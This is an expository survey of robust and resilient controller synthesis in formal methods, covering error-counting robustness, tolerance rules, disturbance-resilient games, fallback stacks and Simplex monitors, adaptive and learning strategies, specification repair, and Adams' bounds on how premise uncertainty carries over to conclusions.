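Control theory measures how far a disturbance pushes a system, but for a program that answers requests, it is often easier to count mistakes. Bloem and colleagues do this in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*. The designer writes an *error specification*, which consists of two cost functions. One totals the environment's errors so far in a run, and the other totals the system's. Neither total can decrease, and a total of zero means that side has kept to its part of the specification.

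A system is *robust* if a finite total of environment errors always leads to a finite total of system errors. It is *k-robust* if, at every point of every run,

S ≤ k·E + c

where E is the environment's total, S is the system's total and c is a constant that is the same for all runs. A smaller k is better. The constant allows some system errors that no environment error explains, so designers also require ordinary correctness, which means that S = 0 whenever E = 0.

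Counting errors is different from comparing outputs. Suppose a specification requires the output to repeat the first input bit forever. Flipping that bit changes every later output, but neither run contains an error.

A finite-state controller's errors are either bounded by a linear function of the environment's errors or have no limit. To see why, take a robust controller that has N combined states with its cost functions. Any long run breaks up into loops of at most N steps, with a few steps left over. If a loop contained a system error but no environment error, the environment could repeat it forever, and the controller would not be robust. So every loop with a system error also contains an environment error. If the cost functions assign the system at most W per step, the controller is k-robust for some k no larger than N·W.

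### Counting the arbiter's errors

Bloem and colleagues consider an arbiter for two clients that must grant each request in the next step but never grant both clients at once. Its proof therefore assumes that the two clients never make requests at the same time. The researchers count one environment error for each pair of simultaneous requests and one system error for each broken guarantee. All three of their controllers satisfy the original specification.

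| Controller | What it does after a collision | System errors after one collision | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | may never grant client 2 again | no limit | none |
| Refusing | grants neither client in the next step | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing | grants client 1 in the next step | 1 | 1 |

A synthesis tool produced the stuck controller. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem and colleagues report several synthesised systems with a "sulk state", which they enter at the environment's first mistake and never leave.

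No controller can have a k below 1 here, because two simultaneous requests force either a missing grant or a double grant. If every error counts as 1, a controller that grants both clients after a collision would also be 1-robust. If a double grant could corrupt the shared resource, the designer has to weight it more heavily than a missing grant.

The designer also has to decide where counting resumes after an error. An ordinary automaton for "every request gets a grant in the next step" enters a dead state at the first violation and stays there, so it can't count a second one. A *reset* instead sends the automaton back to its start, while a *skip* leaves it where it was. Suppose a client makes two requests in a row and gets no grant. With a reset, the automaton records one error and loses the second request, which arrived in the same step as the error. Bloem and colleagues also give an automaton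 that mixes resets and skips, which keeps the second request pending and so records two errors.

The difference shows up when collisions follow each other closely. The table counts system errors over four collisions.

| Controller and counting rule | Four collisions in a row | A quiet step after each collision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, reset | 4 | 8 |
| Refusing, unanswered requests | 8 | 8 |
| Choosing, reset | 2 | 4 |
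| Choosing, unanswered requests | 4 | 4 |

Since k describes the worst case, it remains 2 for the refusing controller and 1 for the choosing one under both rules. In other specifications, a reset can make a controller look better than it is. Bloem and colleagues prove that if every error counts as 1 and resets the whole specification, any specification that a controller can satisfy has a 1-robust controller, which an algorithm can find in linear time. The system may make one error after each environment error, and then both sides start afresh. For a print server, starting afresh might mean forgetting every job in the queue, so an error that counts as 1 could lose a user forty documents.

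### Finding the best controller

The synthesis algorithm turns the error specification into a game in which the system picks outputs, the environment picks inputs, and each round has a cost for each side. For robustness alone, the system wins if the play satisfies

(system errors recur forever) → (environment errors recur forever)

This is called a one-pair Streett condition. If the error specification has n states, the algorithm takes time proportional to n² and to the number of possible combinations of inputs and outputs.

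Finding the smallest k takes a *ratio game*, in which the system tries to minimise the long-run ratio of its own errors to the environment's. To test whether it can keep the ratio at or below a/b, the algorithm gives each move a single weight,

b · (system cost) − a · (environment cost)

and checks whether the system can keep the average weight at or below zero. For k = 1 in the arbiter, the weight is the system's cost minus the environment's. If collisions never stop and each unanswered request counts, the refusing controller averages 2 − 1 = 1 per step and fails the test. The choosing controller averages 1 − 1 = 0 and passes. Only finitely many ratios are possible, so a binary search finds the best one.

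This takes much more computation than solving the Streett game. The running-time bound grows roughly with the sixth power of n and the square of the largest cost, so raising the cost of a double grant from 1 to 1000 multiplies the bound by about a million. Checking the robustness of a finished controller is far easier, since the checker only has to look for a loop with a system error and no environment error.

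The method also lets a controller improve its score by provoking environment errors, much as some controllers win by making their assumptions fail. Each environment error makes the ratio smaller. Because k covers only the worst case, the algorithm treats two controllers with the same k as equally good, even if one makes fewer errors in most runs.

In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) applied the simpler notion, that finitely many environment errors should lead to only finitely many system errors, to GR(1) specifications. They added two flags to the game, one for broken safety assumptions and one for broken safety guarantees. The system must then satisfy two Streett conditions at once, one for its liveness goals and one for recovery. They compared their synthesis tool with and without this extension on arbiters of different sizes.

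| Clients | Standard: lines of circuit code | Standard: synthesis time (s) | Robust: lines of circuit code | Robust: synthesis time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 0.04 | 501 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 324 | 0.18 | 5,614 | 11.13 |
| 10 | 1,072 | 0.81 | 90,215 | 3,485 |
| 15 | 2,215 | 3.30 | 6.2 million | 26,172 |

In simulations, the robust controllers usually made at most one error before recovering. But with 15 clients, synthesis took over seven hours and the code was about 2800 times as long. An engineer could write an arbiter that serves one of the colliding clients in far less code, so this growth seems to come from the synthesis method rather than from robustness itself.

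### Liveness guarantees

A liveness property such as "every hungry philosopher eventually eats" does not fail at any single step, so its failed steps can't be counted. *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, instead counts how many separate assumptions and guarantees fail over the whole run.

One example is a version of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. A scheduler decides who eats, must let each philosopher continue until full, and must eventually feed everyone who is hungry. Its design assumes that everyone who eats eventually gets full. If one philosopher never does, the number who starve depends on the scheduler.

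| Scheduler | Philosophers who starve |
|---|---|
| One philosopher eats at a time, in turn | 4 |
| Fixed pairs eat, and the next pair waits until both have finished | 3 |
| As soon as one finishes, another with two free chopsticks starts | 2 |

At least two philosophers must starve, because the insatiable philosopher's neighbours can never get both chopsticks. Bloem and colleagues' own tool, given only the ordinary specification, had produced a scheduler that starved three.

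The scheduler can't change its behaviour after the assumption fails, because it can never detect that a philosopher will stay hungry forever. It has to schedule the other philosophers well from the beginning. For the same reason, a robust system can't break a safety guarantee in response to a liveness failure.

One number may not be enough to compare schedulers. Bloem and colleagues compare two schedulers for seven philosophers, one that lets two eat at once and one that lets three. If one philosopher never stops eating, both schedulers can limit the damage to two starving neighbours. If two philosophers who are not neighbours never stop eating, the other five starve under the first scheduler, but only four starve under the second. A designer who cares about this case has to set a separate requirement for when two assumptions fail.

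The designer ranks the possible requirements, and the algorithm tries them from the most demanding down until it finds one that a controller can meet. Each requirement becomes a set of GR(1) implications that must all hold. Each extra implication multiplies the bound on solving time by at least the number of states, and writing "any four of these five" as implications can make the formula exponentially longer. The approach also does not account for recovery. In the dining philosophers problem, a philosopher who eats for a very long time and then stops has violated nothing, and the neighbours may have to wait that long.

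### Tolerating a limited number of recent violations

A designer who wants no system errors while violations are rare can use a k-resilient controller, which keeps every guarantee through up to k violations between quiet periods. The ordinary GR(1) algorithm can build such controllers from a modified specification. It can also list the best available trade-offs between assumptions, since a controller that tolerates more violations of one may tolerate fewer of another.

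A surprisingly high tolerance can mean that the specification requires too little. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) gives the example of a delivery robot that must avoid an obstacle and must visit a goal region whenever it receives a signal. The signal may come only if the robot has just declared itself ready. The proof assumes that the robot moves where its controller directs it. Since the goal is one cell away from the obstacle, the controller should be able to tolerate only one wrong move, but the analysis gave a tolerance of five. The designer had forgotten to require that the robot declare itself ready infinitely often, so a controller could avoid the dangerous trip by never declaring the robot ready. Adding that requirement lowered the tolerance to one.

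Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, let the designer write the tolerance rule as a formula. For example, the assumption may fail at most K times in the last B steps, or at most K times since the last B consecutive steps without a failure. They call a controller's guarantee *hard robustness* if it must meet its commitment whenever the rule holds. Rules that permit more failures give stronger controllers, but if a rule permits too many, no controller can satisfy it. They order twelve rules by logical implication and advise designers to use the weakest one for which a controller exists.

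Pandya and Wakankar tested this on a bus arbiter with four clients. The arbiter can serve one client per step, and must serve any client that keeps requesting for three steps. It assumes that at most two clients make requests in the same step. They then calculated how often each controller would meet its commitment if all 16 combinations of requests were equally likely, which would make the assumption fail in 5 of every 16 steps on average.

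| The controller must meet its commitment if | Share of steps in which it does |
|---|---|
| the assumption has never failed | 0% |
| the assumption holds now | 68.8% |
| it failed at most once in the last 3 steps | 76.8% |
| it never failed twice in a row in the last 3 steps | 83.5% |

The first controller scores zero because random requests soon break the assumption, which permanently ends its obligation. Each of the other three percentages equals the chance that the corresponding rule holds under random requests. The second, for example, is 11/16. These controllers therefore met their commitment when they had to and almost never otherwise, although they often could have.

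Pandya and Wakankar fix this with *soft robustness*. Among the outputs that the hard rule allows, the controller picks those that maximise the expected number of successes over the next 50 steps, whether or not the assumption holds. All the arbiters then met their commitment more than 99% of the time, including the one that had scored zero. The optimisation assumes that all input sequences are equally likely, so the figure may not hold for clients whose requests come in bursts. The hard rule still applies to every sequence of requests, and arbiters with nearly the same average can differ in which sequences they are guaranteed to handle.

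### Surviving moves that go wrong

An actuator can also fail to carry out the controller's decision. A designer can add each possible wrong outcome to the transition model as a move that the environment may choose. A controller that wins the resulting game works however often these failures occur. But the environment can cause a failure at every opportunity, so there may be no winning controller even if real failures are rare.

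Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed a less pessimistic model for safety games. The designer adds *disturbance edges*, which show where the system may end up when its move goes wrong, without specifying how often this happens. The algorithm looks for a controller that survives as many disturbances as possible. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the method to a much larger class of games, including those with liveness goals.

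They illustrate the possibilities with a girl, Alice, whose father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she sends her younger brother, he might drop the jug, and even one drop is a disaster. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry with her for not going herself, which she can tolerate any finite number of times but not infinitely many. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. All three strategies win in the ordinary game, which has no disturbances, so an ordinary synthesis algorithm doesn't distinguish between them.

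The algorithm works backwards from the positions where the system would lose even without a disturbance. If a disturbance edge leads to one of these from another position, a single disturbance may be enough to make the system lose from that other position. The environment may also force the system into such a vulnerable position with ordinary moves, so the algorithm solves the ordinary game again with the vulnerable positions marked as unsafe. By repeating these steps, it finds the positions from which two disturbances are enough, then three, and so on. It separates the remaining positions into those where the system survives any finite number of disturbances and those where it survives infinitely many.

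In a safety game, the controller can avoid harmful disturbance edges. With a liveness goal, it may eventually have to pass through a risky position, because waiting forever also loses. Even so, computing an optimally resilient controller takes little extra computation, because the number of calls to an ordinary game solver grows only linearly with the size of the game. The resulting controller needs no more memory than an ordinary winning one.

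*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) adds known probabilities to this model. In its example, a drone can fly to its target by a route close to some trees or by one farther from them. Both routes reach the target in calm air, but only the second still does if there is a gust. The paper defines a strategy's *breaking point* as the smallest number of disturbances that makes its probability of success too low.

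When a system is probabilistic, disturbances can be counted as the maximum in any one run or as the average (expected) number across runs. In one small example, the system must succeed with a probability above 0.4. One disturbance per run can't break the strategy but two can, so its worst-case breaking point is 2. An adversary can also break it with only 1.1 disturbances on average, by always disturbing the first decision and disturbing the second decision one time in five. The worst-case number matters if the disturbances in each run are limited, and the average matters if only their long-run average is limited. For strategies that survive any finite number of disturbances, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances must be to break them. Computing the expected breaking point of a given simple strategy takes polynomial time, whereas their algorithm for the worst case uses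 polynomial space and may take much longer.

### What the designer has to supply

These methods need different information, and they also give different guarantees about what happens when violations become more frequent.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Error counts | a cost for each error, and where counting resumes | at most k system errors per environment error, plus a constant |
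| Counts of failed liveness properties | a ranking of the acceptable losses | a minimum number of guarantees for each number of failed assumptions |
| Tolerance rules | a limit on recent violations | full service while violations stay within the limit |
| Wrong outcomes as environment moves | every possible wrong outcome | full service however often they happen |
| Disturbance edges | every possible wrong outcome | full service up to the largest number of disturbances that any controller can survive |

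Error counts give graceful degradation because each further environment error allows only a limited number of further system errors. Tolerance rules give a threshold guarantee, and so do disturbance edges when the tolerable number is finite. A designer could reasonably prefer a threshold guarantee for a robot near an obstacle, where even one system error is too many, and error counts for a busy server.

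With disturbance edges, the designer does not have to estimate how often something will go wrong, but must still work out what can go wrong. If the drone's model includes only gusts that push it one cell sideways, the controller may withstand several of them. The proof does not cover even a single gust that pushes it two cells, because the model has no edge for it.

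## What should a controller do once an assumption has visibly failed?

The robust and resilient controllers described so far use, from the start, a strategy designed for the worst-case environment. A controller can also monitor its environment and change strategy once the evidence shows an assumption is false.

A controller can have conclusive evidence of failure only for safety assumptions. A liveness assumption such as "this door opens again and again" never visibly fails, because a shut door might still open later. One option is to set a deadline, such as "the door opens at least once an hour". The controller can then see the assumption fail, but it may stop relying on a door that is merely slow. Another option is to keep a score that falls for as long as the door stays shut.

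### Falling back one tier at a time

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, build a stack of controllers in which each tier has its own model of the environment and its own guarantee. Higher tiers have stronger guarantees but depend on stronger assumptions. Their example is a robot that surveys five regions of a city, where it may find rewards or suffer damage.

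| Tier | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | each region's reward is predictable | the robot keeps collecting reward 1 and at least one other reward |
| 3 | region 1 gives reward 1 within five attempts | the robot gets reward 1 within seven actions |
| 2 | the robot always arrives where it was heading | the robot keeps collecting reward 1 and returning to base |
| 1 | the robot may end up in a neighbouring region | the robot never suffers one particular kind of damage |

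To detect failures, the software adds a transition to each tier's controller for every event that the tier's model rules out. If such an event occurs, that tier and all the tiers above it shut down. Suppose the robot visits region 1 and finds reward 2. Tier 4's model rules this out, so the robot drops to tier 3. If it keeps finding reward 2 there for too many visits, it drops to tier 2. If it then heads for region 1 and arrives in region 3, it drops to tier 1.

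Dropping to a lower tier is safe only if the robot has not already done something that tier forbids. The synthesis algorithm therefore works from the bottom up, and each controller may choose only moves that the controller below it allows. On tier 1 the robot never heads for region 3, because it might end up in region 4 and be damaged. It must therefore avoid region 3 on tier 4 as well, even though tier 4 assumes that it never goes astray.

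The robot can return to a higher tier if the software can synthesise a new controller for that tier from an estimate of the current state. D'Ippolito and colleagues do not specify when the software should try this. Synthesising the four-tier stack took about three seconds on a laptop. They ran a similar stack on a small humanoid robot, with coloured balls as rewards. When they broke an assumption about how often damage would occur, the robot dropped a tier and went to get a repair.

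The tiers form a single chain, so the stack handles some combinations of failures badly. No tier combines unreliable movement with predictable rewards, so if the robot goes astray once, it drops from tier 4 straight to tier 1 and no longer has to collect anything, even if the rewards are still perfectly predictable.

Detection can also come too late. In one example run, tier 1 shuts down because the robot suffers the damage that tier 1 was meant to prevent, in a region where such damage was impossible under the model.

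### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses when to switch controllers. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but is unverified with a simple controller that has a safety proof. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when the system nears a state from which that controller could not recover.

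The monitor has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the car every half second, and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 45 metres from the wall, the car can still stop. But if the monitor waits until its next check, the car may by then have travelled 10.25 metres and reached 21 metres per second. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, with only 34.75 left. The monitor must therefore switch at about 54 metres.

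A Simplex monitor checks the state of the car, so it can trigger the switch without identifying which assumption has failed, or whether any has. This works equally well for a software bug, a bad sensor model or a poorly trained neural network, provided that the monitor's own measurements are right. Simplex leaves the complex controller free until the last safe moment, whereas the stack ensures recovery by restricting what the higher tiers may do from the start.

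The simple controller's proof still depends on assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 21 metres per second takes about 55 metres, and the same rule can let the car hit the wall. Fallbacks that rarely run also have other hazards.

### Strategies that no other strategy beats

Both designs need a fallback that is proven to work, and sometimes none exists because no strategy can guarantee the goal. Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin studied *best-effort* strategies for this case in 2021. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other succeeds, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it.

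Suppose a robot must reach a kitchen with a front door and a back door, and someone else controls both doors. Trying a door succeeds in some environments and staying in the hall succeeds in none, so staying is not a best effort. Trying the front door first and trying the back door first can both be best efforts, since each may succeed where the other fails.

A best-effort strategy has to respond well to whatever has happened so far. If the robot can now force success, it must do so. If it can't force success but could still succeed with some luck, it must keep that possibility open. It may do anything only when success has become impossible. Best-effort strategies always exist, and finding one is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

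The last of these rules is a weakness when the goal has several parts. If someone bricks up one of the ten rooms that a robot must keep cleaning, the full goal becomes impossible, and a best-effort robot may leave the other nine uncleaned.

*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* avoids some of this by using the five truth values of robust LTL. After every history, an *adaptive* strategy secures the highest value it can still force. In one example, a property p should always hold. Against an environment that plays well, the system can only make p hold at every other step, which has the value 0011. If the environment makes one particular mistake, the system can reach a position where p holds at every later step, which has the value 0111. An ordinary strategy only has to secure 0011, so it may go back to the start instead, whereas an adaptive strategy secures 0111. Each such mistake raises the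 value the system can force, so with five values there can be at most four such mistakes.

Some adaptive strategies never give the environment a chance to make a mistake. In the same example, the system can go directly to the positions where p holds at every other step, and so never pass the point where the environment might err. A *strongly adaptive* strategy takes the route through that point. Every game of this kind has an adaptive strategy, but some have no strongly adaptive one. Computing either takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does.

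An adaptive strategy benefits only from mistakes that the environment can't reverse. A door that has opened every day for a year could still stay shut from tomorrow. The robot can't guarantee regular visits to the room behind it, so the year of daily openings hasn't changed the value that the robot can guarantee.

### Learning which assumptions hold

Krishna and colleagues designed a controller that does learn from such a record. They illustrate the need for it with a repeated game of matching pennies. In each round, the controller shows heads or tails. The environment sees this, then shows a side of its own coin or shows nothing. The controller must match on heads infinitely often and on tails infinitely often, assuming the environment shows each side infinitely often.

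Any strategy that is certain to satisfy this specification must eventually show heads until the environment shows heads, then tails until it shows tails, and so on. If the environment permanently stops showing heads, the controller gets stuck on heads and never makes another match. It still satisfies the specification, because an assumption is false, but it would do better to switch to tails and match the environment's tails.

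Before deployment, an algorithm builds a library with one strategy for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy fulfils as many guarantees as possible when only the assumptions in its subset hold. It must also leave the environment able to fulfil all of those assumptions, so the vacuum-cleaning robot must not block a door. Matching pennies needs four strategies, one each for when both heads and tails keep recurring, only heads does, only tails does, and neither does.

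At run time, a monitor gives each assumption a score that starts at 1. At each step where the assumed event does not occur, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 − α. When the event occurs, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1, so that later absences lower the score more slowly. The score approaches 1 if the gaps between occurrences have an upper limit, even an unknown one, and approaches 0 if the event stops occurring.

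The controller then weighs the subsets against each other. For a non-empty subset B at step t, it computes

x = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, r), where r = 1/ln(3 + t)

and gives B the weight (1 + x)/(1 − x). For the empty subset, a separate monitor keeps a score u for "any of the assumed events occurs", and x is the smaller of 1 − 2u and 1 − r. The controller divides each weight by the total to get a probability, and at every step it draws a strategy at random from the library with these probabilities.

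Suppose that at step 145, where r is 0.2, heads has a score of 0.1, and tails and u each have a score of 0.9.

| What recurs | x | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails only | 0.7 | 5.67 | 84.5% |
| heads and tails | −0.1 | 0.82 | 12.2% |
| heads only | −0.8 | 0.11 | 1.7% |
| neither | −0.8 | 0.11 | 1.7% |

The controller will usually show tails, which is the right choice if heads has stopped for good.

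Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the controller converges to the library's best strategy for the assumptions that hold. The proof replaces the original assumptions with two new ones about the environment. First, as long as the controller leaves the environment able to fulfil all the original assumptions, its actions must not affect which of them hold. Second, for any fixed controller strategy, the gaps between occurrences of a recurring event must be bounded. A door that opens only while the robot is far away, and closes as it approaches, can violate these new assumptions. The assumptions seem reasonable for doors on a timer, but much less so for an attacker.

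The theorem also allows early mistakes that the controller can't undo. While it is still learning, the controller may pass through a one-way door into a part of the building where it can do less. After that, it only has to do as well as is possible within that part.

Convergence in the limit can also be very slow. The longer a door worked before it jammed, the longer the robot takes to detect the jam. With the settings that Krishna and colleagues use in their experiments (α starts at 0.5, and λ is 0.9), the score of an event that stops after 10 occurrences falls below one half in 4 steps. After 50 occurrences it takes 269 steps, and after 100 it takes about 52,000.

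They tested a prototype on 12 small problems, each with two or three assumptions and two or three guarantees. They compared it with a method that computes a single robust strategy that also never blocks the environment. The library was faster to compute in 8 of the 12 cases. On the hardest problem, a scheduler with three assumptions and three guarantees, the library took 46 minutes to compute, while the other method had not finished after an hour. The library's size and the work needed to compute it still grow exponentially. A robot with ten doors and ten rooms would need 1024 strategies, and the algorithm would have to solve about a million games to find them.

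In simulations, the probability of choosing the right strategy rose above 99% and stayed there after 72 to 274 steps on average, with 193 for matching pennies. The published formula can't produce these figures. In the table above, even perfect scores of 0 for heads and 1 for tails and u would give "tails only" a probability of just 93%. Because r shrinks so slowly, passing 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The prototype presumably handles r differently, so the simulations are weak evidence about the version the proof covers.

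When the environment includes people, a controller may be able to ask them for the cooperation it needs. *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) develops robots that cooperate with people whenever possible and request cooperation only when necessary.

### Weakening the specification

A library covers only assumptions that the designer wrote down, each of which either holds or fails. After an unexpected event, it may be better to replace a failed assumption with a weaker one that is still true, and then synthesise a new controller. Georgescu and colleagues automate this for GR(1) specifications. Their method takes a recorded run that breaks an assumption and looks for weaker assumptions that allow the run. It weakens the guarantees only if no controller could otherwise meet them.

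One example is a pump in a coal mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and one day they do. The simplest repair is to delete the false assumption and then as few guarantees as possible. This means dropping either the methane rule, which results in a controller that runs the pump all the time, or the water rule, which results in one that never runs it. A much better repair is to weaken the water rule to "if the water is high and there is no methane, run the pump".

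To find repairs like this, the method can weaken a formula by adding a condition to the "if" part, adding an alternative to the "then" part, or changing "now" to "eventually". After weakening the assumptions, it checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If none can, the checker returns a strategy the environment can use to defeat every controller. The method extracts example runs from that strategy, weakens the guarantees just enough to permit them, and checks again.

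Georgescu and colleagues compared the method with simple deletion on five case studies, and by their criteria it found a better specification each time. For the bus arbiter and one of two traffic examples, it kept every guarantee, while deletion lost some. They report that all five results keep the original guarantees in full. This is hard to accept at face value for the mine pump, since the guarantees would require the pump to be both on and off when high water and methane coincide. When discussing the search, they also describe the pump as the only case in which some of the preferred candidates needed weaker guarantees.

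Logic alone doesn't determine whether the controller should keep the methane rule or the water rule, so someone has to specify that an explosion is worse than a flood.

Georgescu and colleagues warn against weakening a failed assumption as far as possible, even though a weaker assumption lets the new controller work in more environments. Suppose a server's specification assumes that overloads never happen, and one happens at 3 a.m. An engineer could change the assumption to "overloads happen only at night", which allows any number of them each night. If a single overload then happens at noon, the assumption has to become weaker still. There may be no controller that can handle both unlimited overloads at night and some during the day, in which case the engineer would have to give up part of the guarantee. Assuming "at most one overload per hour" would have covered both events, possibly without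 any loss to the guarantee.

They therefore prefer the strongest assumption that fits what has happened so far, here "at most one overload per hour, and only at night". They prove that combining the assumptions of several valid repairs in this way always gives another valid repair. The noon overload would then require dropping only the "only at night" condition. But a stronger assumption is likely to fail sooner, and after each failure the system has no proof until it gets a new controller.

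That wait can be long, since the search went through 4571 candidate specifications to find one for the mine pump. Georgescu and colleagues say the method is too slow to use while a system is running, so for now engineers would have to predict likely failures and prepare the weaker specifications in advance. This would be much like building a stack of controllers, with a computer proposing the lower tiers.

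## How likely is a conclusion to fail when its premises are only probable?

Designers who can't be certain that an assumption will hold may still be able to estimate its probability. Logicians have worked out how doubt about an argument's premises carries over to its conclusion. Their results apply to formal guarantees because a proof is an argument from the assumptions to the guarantee.

### Adding up doubts

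The uncertainty U of a statement is the probability that it is false. Patrick Suppes proved the basic theorem in 1966, and Ernest Adams built a theory on it. If a conclusion follows logically from n premises, then

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

The proof takes two steps. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

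Suppose a robot's safety proof assumes that the floor is dry, the map is current and the brakes work. If each assumption has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that the robot is unsafe is at most 3%. This limit holds even if the assumptions aren't independent.

The bound can't be improved without more information. Adams and Levine (1975) state in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. The robot's probability of being unsafe reaches 3% if no two of its three assumptions ever fail together and it is unsafe whenever one of them fails.

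Adams also called an argument probabilistically valid if its conclusion's uncertainty can never exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Equivalently, we can make the conclusion as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that these are exactly the arguments that are valid in ordinary logic. So even a brittle guarantee becomes only slightly less reliable when its assumptions have a small chance of failing. For example, a single overload may void a server's guarantee, but the guarantee is very unlikely to fail if overloads are very unlikely.

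The more premises a conclusion needs, the more probable each may have to be. To be 99% sure of a conclusion that needs ten equally uncertain premises, we may need to be 99.9% sure of each. The lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with 1000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. Together, the 1000 statements that each ticket will lose imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. This is consistent with the theorem, since 1000 uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1. In general, if every premise has uncertainty e and the conclusion needs all of them, the theorem guarantees nothing once there are 1/e premises.

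### Arguments with premises to spare

Some conclusions still follow when a premise is removed. Suppose a drone gets home if its battery lasts (A) and at least one of its two radio links works (B or C). The conclusion "A and (B or C)" follows from just A and B, or from just A and C.

Adams and Levine call a set of premises *essential* if the conclusion no longer follows without that set. Here {A} is essential. {B, C} is essential too, although neither link is essential by itself. A premise's *degree of essentialness* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential set that contains it, or 0 if the premise is irrelevant. The battery has degree 1, and each link has degree ½. These degrees give a better bound:

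U(conclusion) ≤ E₁·U₁ + … + Eₙ·Uₙ

where Eᵢ is the degree of premise i and Uᵢ is its uncertainty. If the battery has an uncertainty of 1% and each link 4%, the plain sum is 9% and the weighted sum is 5%. Adding the irrelevant premise "the camera works", with an uncertainty of 10%, would raise the plain sum to 19% and leave the weighted sum at 5%.

The weighted sum can exceed the true maximum. If one link has an uncertainty of 4% and the other 10%, the weighted sum is 8%. But both links can't fail together more often than the more reliable link fails, so the true maximum is 1% + 4% = 5%. Adams and Levine show how to compute such maxima with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

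Now suppose the drone has three position sensors and needs at least two of them to work. Each sensor belongs to an essential set of two, so each has degree ½. If each sensor fails with probability e, the weighted sum is 1.5e. The same bound follows from the average number of failed sensors, which is 3e. If two or more sensors failed with probability above 1.5e, that average would be more than 3e.

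At e = 10%, that maximum is 15%, which is worse than relying on one sensor. It occurs if the sensors always fail in pairs and each pair has a 5% probability of failing.

The same method works for large numbers of premises. Adams and Levine consider a survey with 1000 entries of the form "person 1 is a Democrat", "person 2 is a Democrat" and so on, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. For the conclusion that all 1000 are Democrats, the uncertainties add up to 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The conclusion "more than 900 are Democrats" fails only if at least 100 entries are wrong. The smallest essential sets therefore have 100 members, and the bound is

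1000 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.2

An uncertainty of 0.2 can be correct even when only 20 entries are wrong on average. It would be correct if there were a one-in-five chance that a computer fault had corrupted 100 entries at random, and no other source of error. If the errors were independent instead, the probability of 100 or more errors would be below 10⁻³⁶.

### What independence buys

The table shows how likely the drone's three sensors are to let it down if each fails with a probability of 10%.

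| The drone needs | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Sensors fail in pairs | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 30% | 27.1% | 15% | 10% |
| at least two | 0% | 2.8% | 15% | 10% |
| at least one | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |

If the drone needs all three sensors, the risk is only slightly lower than the worst case when the sensors fail independently. A common cause of failure lowers it further, because failures that happen together affect fewer flights. If the drone has more sensors than it needs, independence greatly reduces the risk, but a common cause such as icing can remove the whole benefit.

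Independence is therefore a further assumption, and Adams and Levine stress that it is an empirical one. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion follows logically but owes its high probability to independence. For example, suppose we compare ten clocks in pairs, and all 45 comparisons indicate that the two clocks agree. If each comparison has an uncertainty of 10%, the conclusion that all ten clocks agree could still have an uncertainty of 50%. If the comparisons' errors are independent, the uncertainty is only about 2%, even when each comparison is right just two times in three. (This calculation treats every way of grouping the clocks as equally likely beforehand.)

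Engineers need the same kind of evidence about common causes to estimate how likely a group of servers is to have more faults than it can tolerate.

### Assumptions that must hold at every step

An assumption of the form "always a" is really a long list of premises, one for each step. If a fails with probability e at each of N steps, the theorem gives

U(guarantee) ≤ N·e

Suppose a server has a one-in-a-million chance of overload in any given second, and its guarantee assumes that overloads never happen.

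| Running time | Bound on the chance that the guarantee fails | Chance of an overload if seconds are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 1 day | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 1 week | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| 12 days | 100% | 64.5% |

After 12 days the bound is useless. Assuming overloads are independent doesn't help much, because an overload is almost certain over a long enough run. Clustering would help more. If overloads always came in bursts of 100 seconds and their average rate stayed the same, the chance of one on a given day would fall to about 0.09%.

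A better remedy is a guarantee that needs fewer premises. Suppose we can prove that the server answers promptly whenever the last ten seconds were free of overload. The guarantee for any one second then has only ten premises, so it fails with a probability of at most ten in a million, however long the server has been running. A system that recovers can therefore have a useful guarantee for each moment of a run, even if it has none for the whole run.

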